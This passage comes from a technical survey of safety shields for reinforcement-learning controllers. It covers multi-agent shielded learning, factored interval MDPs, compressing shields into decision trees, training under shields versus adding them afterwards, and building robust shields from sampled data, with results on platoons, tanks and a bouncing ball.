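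Each agent in the platoon depends on the car ahead. Without shields, it would also depend on the car behind, which could ram it. The shields prevent such collisions, so the agents can learn in order from front to back, even though their shields rely on one another in the opposite order. The plant's agents also learn in reverse order, from unit 10 to unit 1.

While an agent learns, the agents still to be trained act at random. This doesn't distort its training, because the learning agent doesn't depend on them, so its observations have the same probabilities in training as in use. If every agent finds its best policy, and that policy is unique, any change to an agent's policy raises at least one agent's cost. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each agent considers only its own.

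In the ten-car platoon, an agent's cost was the sum of its gaps over 100 seconds. The researchers compared cascading learning with a single shielded policy for all cars and with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several neural-network agents together. MAPPO had no shield but received a penalty of 1,600 for every step after a safety violation.

| Method | Total cost in the platoon | Average gap |
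|---|---|---|
| Random actions under the shields | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Best cascading result | 26,435 | 29 m |
| Best MAPPO result, no shield | 16,854 | 19 m |

The single policy hardly improved on random actions, probably because it had to choose for nine cars at once. The best MAPPO policy drove closer than the shielded agents, at the risk of a crash. Other MAPPO runs often had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties. In the plant, cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for the single policy and 291 for MAPPO.

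These results favour training the agents separately under shields, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the shields and how much from the training method. MAPPO ran with default settings and without shields, so its performance with shields is unknown.

### Storing less for each cell

Factored models reduce the large memory needs of interval MDPs if the noise acts on each state variable independently. The probability of reaching a cell is then the product of one probability per dimension, and the model stores bounds only for these per-dimension probabilities.

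The noisy tank from the previous section needs four intervals per cell and action, one for each of its three cells and one for the outside. Ten such tanks together have about a million (4¹⁰) possible outcomes per cell and action. A factored model stores four intervals for each tank, which makes 40.

For *n* dimensions with κ slices each and |*A*| actions, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, compare the two:

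- An ordinary interval MDP stores 2κ²ⁿ|*A*| numbers.
- A factored one stores 2*n*κⁿ⁺¹|*A*|, which is smaller by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/*n*.

Factoring also tightens the guarantee. The worst-case probabilities are now chosen separately for each dimension, so they can no longer include combinations that independent noise could never produce. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* reports that this raised the guaranteed probability of safety by 17 percentage points on average for a building's control system with four variables.

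The largest system in that paper has seven variables, each divided into eight slices, which gives 2,097,152 cells. The factored model needed 2.3 gigabytes, while an ordinary one would have needed about 70 terabytes. The average guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps was 95%. This system is linear and has no control inputs, so the computation only verified its behaviour and did not choose actions. The computation took almost four hours, because the time still grows roughly with the square of the number of cells.

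Eight slices per dimension can be far too few for more complicated motion. For a cart-pole modeled by a neural network, even 192,000 cells in four dimensions gave an average guarantee of only 0.4%.

Nazeri and colleagues build a factored model from recorded transitions, without equations for the motion or the noise, as follows:

1. For each cell and action, collect recorded transitions that start in the cell.
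2. Enlarge each recorded outcome to a box that would contain the outcome from every other state in the cell under the same noise. This requires a known limit on how far apart nearby states can move.
3. In each dimension, count how many boxes lie entirely within each slice and how many touch it.
4. Turn these counts into lower and upper bounds with Clopper–Pearson intervals, so that all the bounds are correct together with 95% confidence.

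Their largest system is a robot that moves on a plane and has to reach a goal. Dividing each of its four variables into 30 slices gives 810,000 cells. The factored model took up 3.4 gigabytes. An ordinary model needed 23.6 times as much, 80 gigabytes, and did not fit into the test computer's memory. With 25,000 transitions per cell and action, the guaranteed probability of success was 87%, and building the model took 2.3 hours.

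The robot has nine actions, so this result required 182 billion transitions. With a control period of one second, a real robot would need almost 5,800 years to record them. Even 1,000 transitions per cell and action, which guaranteed only 50%, would take about 230 years. For a system of this size, the method therefore needs a fast simulator or many robots.

The assumption of independent noise also excludes many hybrid systems. Nazeri and colleagues prove that a factored model cannot correctly represent a system whose probabilities don't split into such a product on the grid. In the bouncing ball, the random share of speed lost in a bounce affects both the height and the velocity at the next decision. The bounces also violate the condition in the second step, as they do the similar condition in Liu's theorem.

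A model built from a finite number of recorded transitions cannot rule out a transition that nobody has observed, so its upper bound on the probability of every transition is above zero. In the worst case these bounds allow, the system has a small probability of entering an unsafe state at each step. Over an unlimited time, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is therefore zero for every controller, even if the real system is almost certain to stay safe. A time limit avoids this problem, as does a known limit on the size of the noise.

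Using the saved memory for smaller cells may not lead to the best possible controller. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove that the error shrinks to zero with cell size for set-valued MDPs, which bound the probabilities of sets of cells, but they find no such guarantee for interval MDPs.

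## Storing the shield and training a controller under it

A finished shield is a table with one entry per cell. Looking up an entry is fast, but the table may not fit into the small computers inside pumps and voltage converters. With two actions, each entry takes two bits, so the 1.43 million cells of the ball's grid need about 358 kilobytes, while small microcontrollers often have only a few tens. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) note in *SOS* that controllers for moderately sized systems can take up gigabytes.

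Most of the table is repetition because neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions. For example, the tank's fifteen-cell shield permits only "on" in the seven lowest cells, both actions in the next cell and only "off" in the seven highest. The whole table therefore reduces to checking whether the level is below 1.4 and, if not, whether it is below 1.6.

### Merging cells into boxes

In more than one dimension, someone has to decide which cells to merge. Brorholt and colleagues do this with an algorithm called CAAP, short for "Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings", which they published with UPPAAL Coshy in 2025. It combines cells into larger boxes, called regions:

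1. Choose a cell that no region covers yet, starting with the lowest ones, and make it a new region.
2. Choose a dimension at random and move the region's upper edge in that dimension to the next grid line.
3. If the larger region breaks one of the three rules below, undo the move and stop growing in that dimension.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the region can't grow in any dimension, then fix it and return to step 1.

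The expansion rules are:

- All cells in the region must permit the same actions.
- The region must not overlap a region that is already fixed.
- The region must not cut any box of the original division in two. Whatever remains of such a box must be empty or a single box.

Suppose a grid has four columns and three rows, and the actions are *hit* and *nohit*. The table shows what each cell permits, followed by the number of the region that it ends up in:

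| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | both, 6 | both, 6 | both, 5 | both, 3 |
| Row 2 | hit, 4 | hit, 4 | both, 5 | both, 3 |
| Row 1 | none, 1 | hit, 2 | hit, 2 | both, 3 |

The first cell of row 1 permits no action and its neighbours permit a hit, so it forms region 1 alone. Region 2 starts in the next cell and grows one column to the right. It can't grow further right or upwards, because either move would add a cell that permits both actions. Region 3 grows from the bottom to the top of column 4, and region 4 takes the two remaining *hit* cells. Region 5 starts in column 3 of row 2. The cell to its right permits the same actions but already belongs to region 3, so the second rule blocks that move and region 5 grows upwards instead. Region 6 takes the last two cells.

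The twelve cells have become six regions. If region 2 had grown upwards first, it would have taken the second cell of row 2 and left two *hit* cells that couldn't be merged with anything, resulting in seven regions. CAAP makes such choices at random and never revises them, so it doesn't always find the division with the fewest regions.

The third rule has no effect on an ordinary grid, where each cell lies either entirely inside a region or entirely outside it. It matters when CAAP runs again on its own output. If region 5 covered only row 2, growing it to the right would take the middle cell out of region 3 and split the rest in two, which could increase the number of regions. When a move breaks this rule, CAAP tries to extend the region to the far edge of the box it cuts, and undoes the move only if that fails.

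### From boxes to a decision tree

A list of regions is slow to search, so the next step turns it into a decision tree. Each inner node compares one variable with a fixed number, and each leaf holds a set of permitted actions. In the example, the first test checks whether the state lies in column 4, which separates region 3 from the rest. The second test separates row 1 from the rows above, and three more tests separate the remaining regions. Finding the permitted actions for column 2 of row 2 takes four of the five tests.

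This tree leaves every region whole, but some arrangements make that impossible. For example, if four boxes are placed like a pinwheel around a fifth, every straight cut across the whole area splits a box. The program therefore looks for tests that split few regions and leave about half of them on each side. Running CAAP again on the resulting tree can remove some of the extra pieces. Brorholt and colleagues found that the first pass achieves most of the reduction and that the size levels off after a few more.

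| Model | Cells | Regions | Reduction | Time to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481-fold | 53 s |
| DC-DC converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240-fold | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667-fold | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7-fold | 0.1 s |

These figures are counts of regions, and the final trees may have slightly more leaves. At eight bytes per test, a tree for the ball's 2,972 regions would take about 24 kilobytes, a fifteenth the size of the table. Finding a state's actions would take about 12 tests if the tree is well balanced.

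The ball's reduction is partly due to a wasteful grid. Half of the grid's cells belong to the location Stop, where the shield permits nothing, so a single box can cover all 715,000 of those cells. The other half still shrinks about 240-fold.

The number of regions depends mainly on the shape of the boundaries between different sets of actions. A boundary parallel to the grid lines needs few boxes, while a slanted or curved one becomes a staircase with a box for almost every step. The changes of coordinates from the previous section therefore also help with storage. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier reduction technique to the satellite's shield and obtained a tree with 4,913 nodes in the original coordinates and 544 in polar coordinates. For the ball, the tree had 940 nodes with height and velocity, and 49 with energy and velocity.

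### Exact trees and approximate ones

CAAP does not change which actions the shield permits in any state, so a proof of the shield's safety still holds. Any errors from missed transitions also remain.

Ordinary decision-tree learning does not guarantee this. It splits the data until each leaf is fairly uniform, then labels the leaf by majority. If an action is safe in eight of a leaf's ten states, the majority label permits it in all ten, including the two where it is unsafe. A few wrong labels are acceptable in most uses of machine learning, but they can cause a shield to fail.

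Some earlier decision trees represented controllers exactly, although Brorholt and colleagues describe earlier work on trees as approximate. Ashok and colleagues built exact trees for UPPAAL Stratego controllers by splitting until the controller allowed the same actions in every state of a leaf. For a cruise control model, this replaced a list of 5,931,154 entries with a tree of 2,713 nodes. A controller for two connected tanks shrank from 23,182 entries to a single node because it always took the same action.

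They also found a safe way to approximate the shield with a smaller tree. A leaf permits an action only if the action is safe in every state of the leaf. If one leaf permits only braking and its neighbour permits braking or keeping speed, the two can merge into a leaf that permits only braking. The smaller tree is still safe but gives the agent less choice. This works only for shields and other strategies that can permit several actions in a state. In a controller with one action per state, two leaves with different actions share no action that a merged leaf could permit.

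In the cruise control model, Ashok and colleagues pruned the shield, trained a new controller under it and stored that controller as an exact tree. The cost is the total distance to the car in front, so lower is better:

| Pruning | Nodes in the controller's tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| Two rounds, nodes with fewer than 10 states left unsplit | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| Two rounds, nodes with fewer than 20 states left unsplit | 1,131 | 14,039 |

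The first pruned version removes more than half the nodes and raises the cost by 60%. The second removes only 118 more and more than triples that higher cost, presumably because it forbids an action the car needs to stay close. Safety is still guaranteed after pruning, but an engineer has to measure performance again.

*dtControl* (2020) presents a tool that produces very small decision trees by choosing a single action for each state. This suits a finished controller, but a shield reduced this way would leave an agent with no choice of actions, and so nothing to learn.

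Trees can also shrink if their tests involve several variables. *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees with Linear Classifiers* (2019) considers a controller that serves channel B when B has more pending requests than channel A. A single test comparing the two numbers expresses this rule, whereas many boxes would be needed to follow the diagonal boundary in steps. Ashok and colleagues hand-built a cruise control tree with 25 nodes, using tests such as how long the front car would take to reach its lowest speed. Finding such tests requires knowledge of the system, which CAAP does not need.

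### A complete run in UPPAAL

Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on the ball with twelve commands, called queries, in UPPAAL:

1. **Learning without a shield.** The first query asks for a strategy that minimises the number of hits in two minutes. Nothing in this objective mentions safety, so the agent learns never to hit the ball. The estimated number of hits is zero, and the ball comes to rest in all 10,000 test games.
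2. **Computing the shield.** One query names the safety property and the grid of 1.43 million cells. The computation takes 218 seconds.
3. **Compressing it.** UPPAAL saves the shield to a file, CAAP reduces it in 53 seconds, and UPPAAL loads the result. CAAP is a separate program, which the researchers would like to build into UPPAAL.
4. **Playing at random.** With only the shield, UPPAAL picks any permitted action. The simulated ball keeps bouncing, but the player hits it more often than necessary.
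5. **Learning under the shield.** The researchers repeat the first query with the compressed shield in place. The new agent needs 34.6 hits per game on average, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.6.
6. **Testing.** None of 10,000 further games fails.

The objective is the same in the first and fifth steps. The engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty for when the agent lets the ball rest, because the shield prevents the agent from doing so.

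### Training with the shield or adding it later

An engineer who already has a trained agent may prefer to add a shield to it. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) compared this with training under the shield from the start, repeating each training and evaluation ten times. The agents trained under the shield generally performed better.

The clearest figures come from cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible. The researchers trained the agent for 12,000 episodes, with a penalty of 10 for each safety violation when it had no shield. Whenever the post-shield blocked an action, it picked one of the safe actions at random. They then tried three more careful ways to choose the replacement, with 4,000 further episodes of optimisation:

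| Agent | Cost | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, replacement chosen to reduce interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, replacement chosen to reduce cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, replacement the agent rates highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

The pre-shielded agent's cost is 39% lower than that of the baseline with random replacement. Choosing the replacement to reduce cost gains only 5%, less than a seventh of the difference, and requires more interventions. Following the agent's own preference makes the cost slightly worse. (The preprint prints this change as −1.1%, but its own cost figures give an increase of 1.1%.)

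The main reason is that the post-shielded agent was trained without the shield. With a small penalty, it can learn to drive so close to the front car that a crash is possible. In use, the shield repeatedly overrides this behavior, and the agent keeps returning to it. The pre-shielded agent trains with the shield, so it learns the best way to drive within the limits. The post-shielded agent's preferences are also a poor guide for choosing a replacement action, because its estimate of each action assumes that it can continue without the shield intervening. A better replacement improves only one step and leaves the rest of the agent's plan unchanged. Sometimes only one safe action remains, so there is no choice of replacement.

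For the ball, the pre-shielded agent also learned faster, and its strategy was much simpler when plotted, because it never had to learn what to do in unsafe regions.

These results concern when the shield is active. They don't show that giving the agent a list of permitted actions works better than correcting its actions, because no experiment used the post-shield during training. An agent that trains with corrections can adapt to them if it learns from them properly.

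Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield makes it brake, and the environment returns a reward. If the agent credits that reward to accelerating, it learns something false about accelerating. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action that the shield actually carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also do this, and describe two ways to treat the rejected action:

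- The agent can give it a penalty. It then learns to avoid the action without ever carrying it out, although the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.
- The agent can give it the same reward as its replacement. Unsafe actions may then become part of the learned policy, because the agent has no reason to avoid something that the shield always turns into a safe action.

In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The correction then stays close to the agent's own choice, and the agent can learn about every rejected action in the list at once.

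A pre-shielded agent still needs its shield after training. It has never tried the blocked actions, so its estimates for them are guesses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports experiments that turned the shield off after 1,000 episodes. The agents still performed better than agents trained without a shield, because the shield had helped them discover a rare reward. Phasing the shield out gradually worked better than turning it off all at once. But only the agents that kept their shields avoided violating the safety property entirely.

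### Returns under different shields

A shield can only remove actions, so it can't raise the best achievable return. If a shielded agent scores higher than an unshielded one on the same reward, the unshielded agent has not found its best policy. The shield has made learning easier, for example by leaving fewer actions to explore.

Whether this benefit outweighs the lost options depends on how precise the shield is. In the 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents for three systems without a shield, with a shield in the original coordinates, and with one in the new coordinates. The satellite's score is the number of destinations it visits. The ball's is the number of hits, and the cart-pole's counts how often the cart moves too far from its starting position:

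| System | Better score | No shield | Original shield | Transformed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Higher | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball | Lower | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Cart-pole | Lower | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The paper describes these figures as cumulative returns over 1,000 episodes, but they must be averages per episode, because 37 hits would be too few to keep a ball bouncing through all 1,000.

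With the original shield, the satellite visits 30% fewer destinations than without a shield, and the cart more often drifts too far. The satellite may visit fewer because it cannot reach destinations in the ring that its original shield wrongly treats as unsafe. With the transformed shield, which has no such ring, the satellite visits 33% more destinations than without a shield.

The researchers didn't design the transformations to improve performance, and they say the theory predicts no such effect. The transformed shield still gives the best score in all three systems, but the differences for the ball are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

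The agents in the table learned in the original coordinates. Under the transformed shield, agents that learned in the new coordinates did worse with the ball and the satellite. With the cart-pole they scored 0.000 in all three cases, better than any agent in the table. Coordinates that suit the shield don't necessarily suit the learner. The shield can convert each state itself, so the agent can learn in different coordinates from the ones the shield uses.

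### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy on any MDP, given enough time and exploration. This guarantee carries over to learning under a fixed shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP:

- With a pre-shield, each state *s* offers only the actions in σ(*s*), and everything else stays the same.
- With a post-shield that replaces a blocked action *a* with a fixed safe action *f*(*s*, *a*), choosing *a* has the same outcomes and rewards as choosing *f*(*s*, *a*).

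The algorithm converges to the best policy for this new MDP, which is the best policy under the shield. If the shield forbids more than necessary, a better safe policy may exist that the agent can never find.

The agent must also observe everything the shield's decisions depend on. For a grid-based shield, this is only the current state. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can have memory, such as a counter for how long a valve has kept its setting, so their agent receives the shield's state as an additional input. Otherwise, the permitted actions could differ between two times when the agent observes the same thing.

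If the shield changes during training, the MDP the agent learns on changes too. This happens when a shield relaxes its risk limit as the agent improves, or when it learns from earlier runs, as Heck and colleagues' probabilistic shields do. It also happens when the shield replaces an unsafe action with the safe action the agent currently rates highest, because those ratings change with every update. Such methods may work well in practice, but this argument applies to them only once the changes stop.

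The guarantee that a shield preserves convergence adds little for agents based on neural networks, because their learning algorithms usually have no proof of convergence even without a shield.

### Connecting a shield to standard training software

UPPAAL contains its own learning algorithms, but most researchers train agents in Python through Gymnasium, a standard interface between agents and simulated environments. Until recently, they had to connect a shield to Gymnasium themselves. Tempest, a tool that computes shields for finite probabilistic models, is written in C++ and produces a table that users had to read into their own programs.

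In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released tempestpy, a Python library that makes this connection. It works in four steps:

1. The user supplies a model in the PRISM language, a common format for probabilistic models, and a safety property, such as avoiding unsafe states for 15 steps.
2. The library computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It does this once, before training.
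3. The user sets a limit, such as 5%, and the shield permits the actions whose risk is within it. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.
4. A wrapper around the environment applies the shield at every step.

The pre-shield wrapper gives the learning algorithm a mask, a list that marks each action as permitted or forbidden. This wrapper works only with algorithms that can use a mask, such as the masked versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning. The post-shield wrapper works with any algorithm, because it changes the action only after the agent has chosen one. The user decides how it picks the replacement.

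The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For a continuous system, this function maps measurements to cells. An error in it makes the shield look up the wrong state, even if the shield is correct.

To help beginners with modelling, the researchers also released MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model automatically, so these environments don't need a translation function. In one environment, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents reached high rewards early and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another environment, an opponent patrols the area, and the shield is designed for the opponent's worst-case behaviour.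 The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. Each result is an average of five training runs.

The library tests each action separately, like the rule in the earlier example with four decisions. An agent that repeatedly takes small permitted risks can therefore exceed the chosen limit over a whole run, even though Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces it. A limit of zero doesn't have this problem, as long as the agent starts in a state where it can avoid all risk.

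tempestpy doesn't replace UPPAAL Coshy for hybrid systems because it has no method for finding the transitions between cells. It also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. The researchers plan to add more compact methods and automatic models for robot simulators. Until then, an engineer could compute and compress a shield in UPPAAL, load the tree into Python and use it to produce the mask. The conversion takes little code, but the guarantee applies to the training runs only if the Python simulator behaves like the UPPAAL model.

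Other groups are building similar tools. In the conference tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use their own open-source library, MASA-Safe-RL, to turn formal definitions such as safety monitors into experiments that readers can run.

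## When the model or the sensors are wrong

The six-cell shield for the tank in the section on the safety game permits only "on" below a level of 1.5 and only "off" from 1.5 upwards. The proof that this shield is safe is correct, but it assumes that each step changes the level by between 1.0 and 1.4. If the real change can be as large as 1.6, that assumption is false. At a level of 1.45 the shield still permits "on", which can raise the level to 3.05 and overflow the tank.

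The obvious response is to rebuild the shield for steps between 1.0 and 1.6. Working with exact levels instead of cells, the iteration goes as follows:

1. Between 1.4 and 1.6, "on" can overflow the tank and "off" can empty it, so these levels have no safe action.
2. Below 0.6, only "on" is possible, and it can land between 1.4 and 1.6. From 2.4 upwards, "off" can do the same.
3. From 0.8 to 1.4, "on" can reach 2.4 or more. From 1.6 to 2.2, "off" can drop the level below 0.6.
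4. Only the levels from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 2.2 to 2.4 remain, and both groups can reach levels that the earlier rounds removed.

No level can be kept safe, so no grid can give a shield. An error of 0.2 in one number voids the proof, and allowing for that error leaves no action that a shield could permit. The engineer then has to change the system, for example by fitting a smaller valve or making decisions more often. The six-cell shield is still safe for steps up to 1.5.

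### Adding a margin for a known error

Suppose the engineer knows a bound ε on the model's error, so that the true state at the end of a period always lies within ε of a state the model allows. The remedy is to enlarge every successor set by ε before solving the game:

Post_ε(*C*, *a*) = all cells that contain a point within ε of a state the model can reach from *C* with action *a*.

Only the third step of the soundness proof changes. The true next state lies within ε of a modelled one, so its cell belongs to Post_ε(*C*, *a*). The resulting shield is safe for every system within the bound. For the tank, ε = 0.1 widens the range from 1.0–1.4 to 0.9–1.5 and the six-cell shield still works, but with ε = 0.2 no shield exists.

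*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves a similar result for finite models. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, it remains valid as long as the model contains every transition of the real system, even if the model also contains extra ones. If the agent must also reach a goal, extra transitions can invalidate the shield, because its guarantee may depend on one that doesn't exist. If the model lacks a real transition, it is generally impossible to construct a shield with the same hard guarantee.

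An engineer often knows the error in a rate of change and has to convert it into an error in the state. If the rate is wrong by at most *e*, and nearby states separate at a relative rate of at most *K* per second, the error after a period *P* is at most

*e*(exp(*KP*) − 1)/*K*,

which is close to *eP* when *KP* is small. It helps to compute a separate bound for each dimension. Suppose the bouncing ball's model ignores air resistance of up to 0.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds without a bounce, the velocity is wrong by at most 0.05 m/s and the height by 2.5 millimetres. With cells 0.02 wide, that is two and a half cells of velocity but only an eighth of a cell of height.

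This calculation fails when a ball bounces. The model may predict that the ball has just landed and is rising at 9 m/s, while the real ball is a millimetre above the ground and still falling at 10 m/s. The velocities differ by 19 m/s, and a margin that large would make every cell unsafe. Hybrid systems are better handled by including the uncertainty in the model, as an unknown acceleration between 0 and 0.5 m/s², and having the reachability method account for every possible value. The successor set then contains both the rising ball and the falling one, but not the states in between.

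Margins are also a bigger problem when control is weak. At a distance of 1, the satellite from the section on reducing the grid moves outwards by only 0.01 per decision. With a margin of more than 0.01, the environment could push it towards an obstacle faster than it can steer away.

### Four sources of error

A margin suits small errors of known size, but errors come from several places and call for different remedies:

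| Source | How it shows in use | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | Periods often end just outside the predicted cells, usually on the same side | Widen the range of the parameter and solve the game again |
| Missing behaviour | After a long time without problems, a period ends far from every predicted cell | Add the behaviour to the model, and define a fallback |
| Delay | Predictions fail mostly just after a change of action, and by more at higher speeds | Let the old action continue in the model for as long as the delay lasts |
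| Imperfect sensing | Readings jump in ways the system cannot move, or two sensors disagree | Permit only actions that are safe in every cell where the state may be |

To notice these signs, the engineer has to record the cell in which each period ends and compare it with the computed successors. A single mismatch proves that the model, the computed transitions or the sensor reading is wrong, often long before anything unsafe happens.

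Behaviour missing from the model is the hardest to guard against, because no bound ε covers an event that nobody has thought of. Including every imaginable failure doesn't work either. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes catastrophically. Assuming they never fail is too optimistic, but a game in which the environment can make them fail at every step is too pessimistic to be useful. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning failures a probability, which makes the guarantee only probabilistic.

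Delay matters because the game assumes that an action takes effect as soon as the controller observes the state. A ball 4.1 metres up and falling at 4 m/s is high enough to hit, but 0.03 seconds later it is at 3.98 metres and a hit does nothing. To include the delay, the model must apply the previous action for the first 0.03 seconds of each period and the new one for the rest. The state must then include the previous action, which doubles the size of the ball's grid.

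With a delay of one full period, no shield can keep the tank safe, even with the original steps of 1.0 to 1.4. If the level is 0.3 and "on" is already under way, the next level will be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7. The controller must choose the following action before it knows that level, but "on" is unsafe from 1.6 upwards and "off" is unsafe below 1.4, so neither is safe across the whole range. Running the iteration on pairs of a level and a pending action removes every pair.

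If the sensor error has a known limit, the shield can find every cell in which the true state could lie and permit only the actions that are safe in all of them. This is sound because the true state is in one of those cells, but there may be no action that is safe in all of them. For example, if the tank's level reading can be off by up to 0.1, a reading of 1.45 means that the true level is between 1.35 and 1.55. The six-cell shield permits only "on" in part of this range and only "off" in the rest, so it can't permit either action. The fifteen-cell shield permits both actions between 1.4 and 1.6 and only "on" just below 1.4, so it can permit "on". It has a safe action for every reading of this tank. The extra permissiveness of a finer grid therefore helps even an agent that doesn't need more choice.

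A shield can do better by remembering earlier readings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* describes a shield that keeps a set of all states the system could be in. After each action, the shield replaces the set with every state the action could lead to, then discards those that don't fit the new observation. It needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. However, a grid of *N* cells has 2^*N* possible sets of cells, so the method needs a lot of computation on large grids.

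### Learning the uncertain part from data

The methods so far assume that the engineer knows how wrong the model can be. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for cases where this is unknown. Indirect methods fit a model to data and then analyse it, but the difference between the fitted model and the real system is hard to quantify. Direct methods derive a controller or a proof from the data without fitting equations.

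Direct methods still need a way to connect observed states to unobserved ones. Samari and colleagues sort the guarantees into three groups: statistical guarantees, which treat the data as random samples; guarantees that use a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how far apart nearby states can move; and guarantees that use known structure, such as monotonicity. The tank is monotone because a higher starting level gives a higher next level under the same action and disturbance. The outcomes from the lower and upper ends of a cell therefore bound the outcomes for the whole cell, so sampling those two points is enough for a proof if the samples include the extreme disturbances.

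Four methods from 2026 build learned uncertainty into a shield or controller. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn transition probabilities before training, and Brorholt and colleagues (2026) learn them during training. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for continuous systems. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a method that learns how often a camera system is wrong.

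| Method | What must be known | Data | What the confidence level covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The possible transitions, or the smallest probability that any of them has | 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action | The whole model, 95% |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The possible transitions | Whatever the agent meets in training | The whole model, 90%, with one estimator; nothing with the default one |
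| Badings and colleagues | A Lipschitz bound | 1,000 to 100,000 samples per cell and action | The whole model, 99.9% |
| Scarbro and Mangal | The exact dynamics | Labelled observations from each state | All observation probabilities together |

The last column matters because a confidence level for one transition is easily mistaken for one that covers the whole model. A model with 100 states and 4 actions has up to 40,000 transitions. With 95% confidence in each probability interval, up to 2,000 intervals may be wrong on average, and a single wrong one could make the shield unsafe. The methods with a guarantee avoid this with a union bound. They divide the total permitted error among the intervals, so that the chance of any being wrong stays within that total.

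Covering the whole model takes less extra data than one might expect. Suppose every sample of an action ends in the same cell, and the engineer wants to show that this happens with a probability of at least 99%. With a permitted error of τ for the interval, the Clopper–Pearson method needs *N* samples such that

(τ/2)^(1/*N*) ≥ 0.99.

For a single transition and τ = 0.05, this takes 368 samples. A grid the size of the ball's, with 1.43 million cells and two actions, has 4.1 trillion possible transitions. Dividing 0.05 among them raises the requirement less than ninefold, to about 3,260 samples. But each pair of a cell and an action needs that many, so the total is 9.3 billion.

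### Robust shields from sampled probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action in each state, compute an interval for the probability of each transition, and build their risk-budget shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals. With 95% confidence, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the risk limit on the real system. The risk limit is itself a probability, separate from the 5% chance that the intervals miss the true probabilities, in which case the limit may not hold.

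Samples alone cannot rule out an unobserved transition, so the researchers assume either that the list of possible transitions is known or that no transition has a probability below some known minimum. In the second case, they sample until the observed outcomes account for so much of the probability that any other outcome would have to fall below the minimum. If the assumed minimum is 1% but a valve jams in one period out of 1,000, the assumption is false and the 95% figure is no longer valid.

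They tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming model, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. For comparison, they built the same kind of shield from the observed frequencies, treating them as exact. That shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently fell short of the required probability of safety. The robust shields met the requirement wherever they could be built. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield existed, as happened with the realistic margin for the tank. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

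The measured safety rates are rough because each comes from 45 episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. Even if all 45 were safe, a 99% confidence interval would include failure rates up to 11%, so the case for the method's safety rests on the proof.

### Shields that improve while the agent learns

Robust shielding needs a simulator that can start from any state. A robot in the real world has no such simulator, and collecting data freely would expose it to the dangers the shield should prevent. Brorholt and colleagues' (2026) method therefore starts with no data and a very cautious shield. It records every transition during training, and every 1,000 episodes it updates the intervals and computes a new shield.

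The first shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show the untried action is safe. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, which it does in one action out of 20. Without this exception, agents in two of the five environments missed the better routes, but the exception makes some unsafe actions unavoidable during training.

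In the environment called "gravity", the agent earns more by passing close to a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives averages over 100 training runs:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| From the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, default estimator | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, estimator with a guarantee | −2.56 | 0.0% |

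The estimator with the guarantee needs more data than the agent collects, so its shield stays too strict for the agent to get any reward. The default estimator adjusts its intervals faster but has no guarantee for any finite amount of data.

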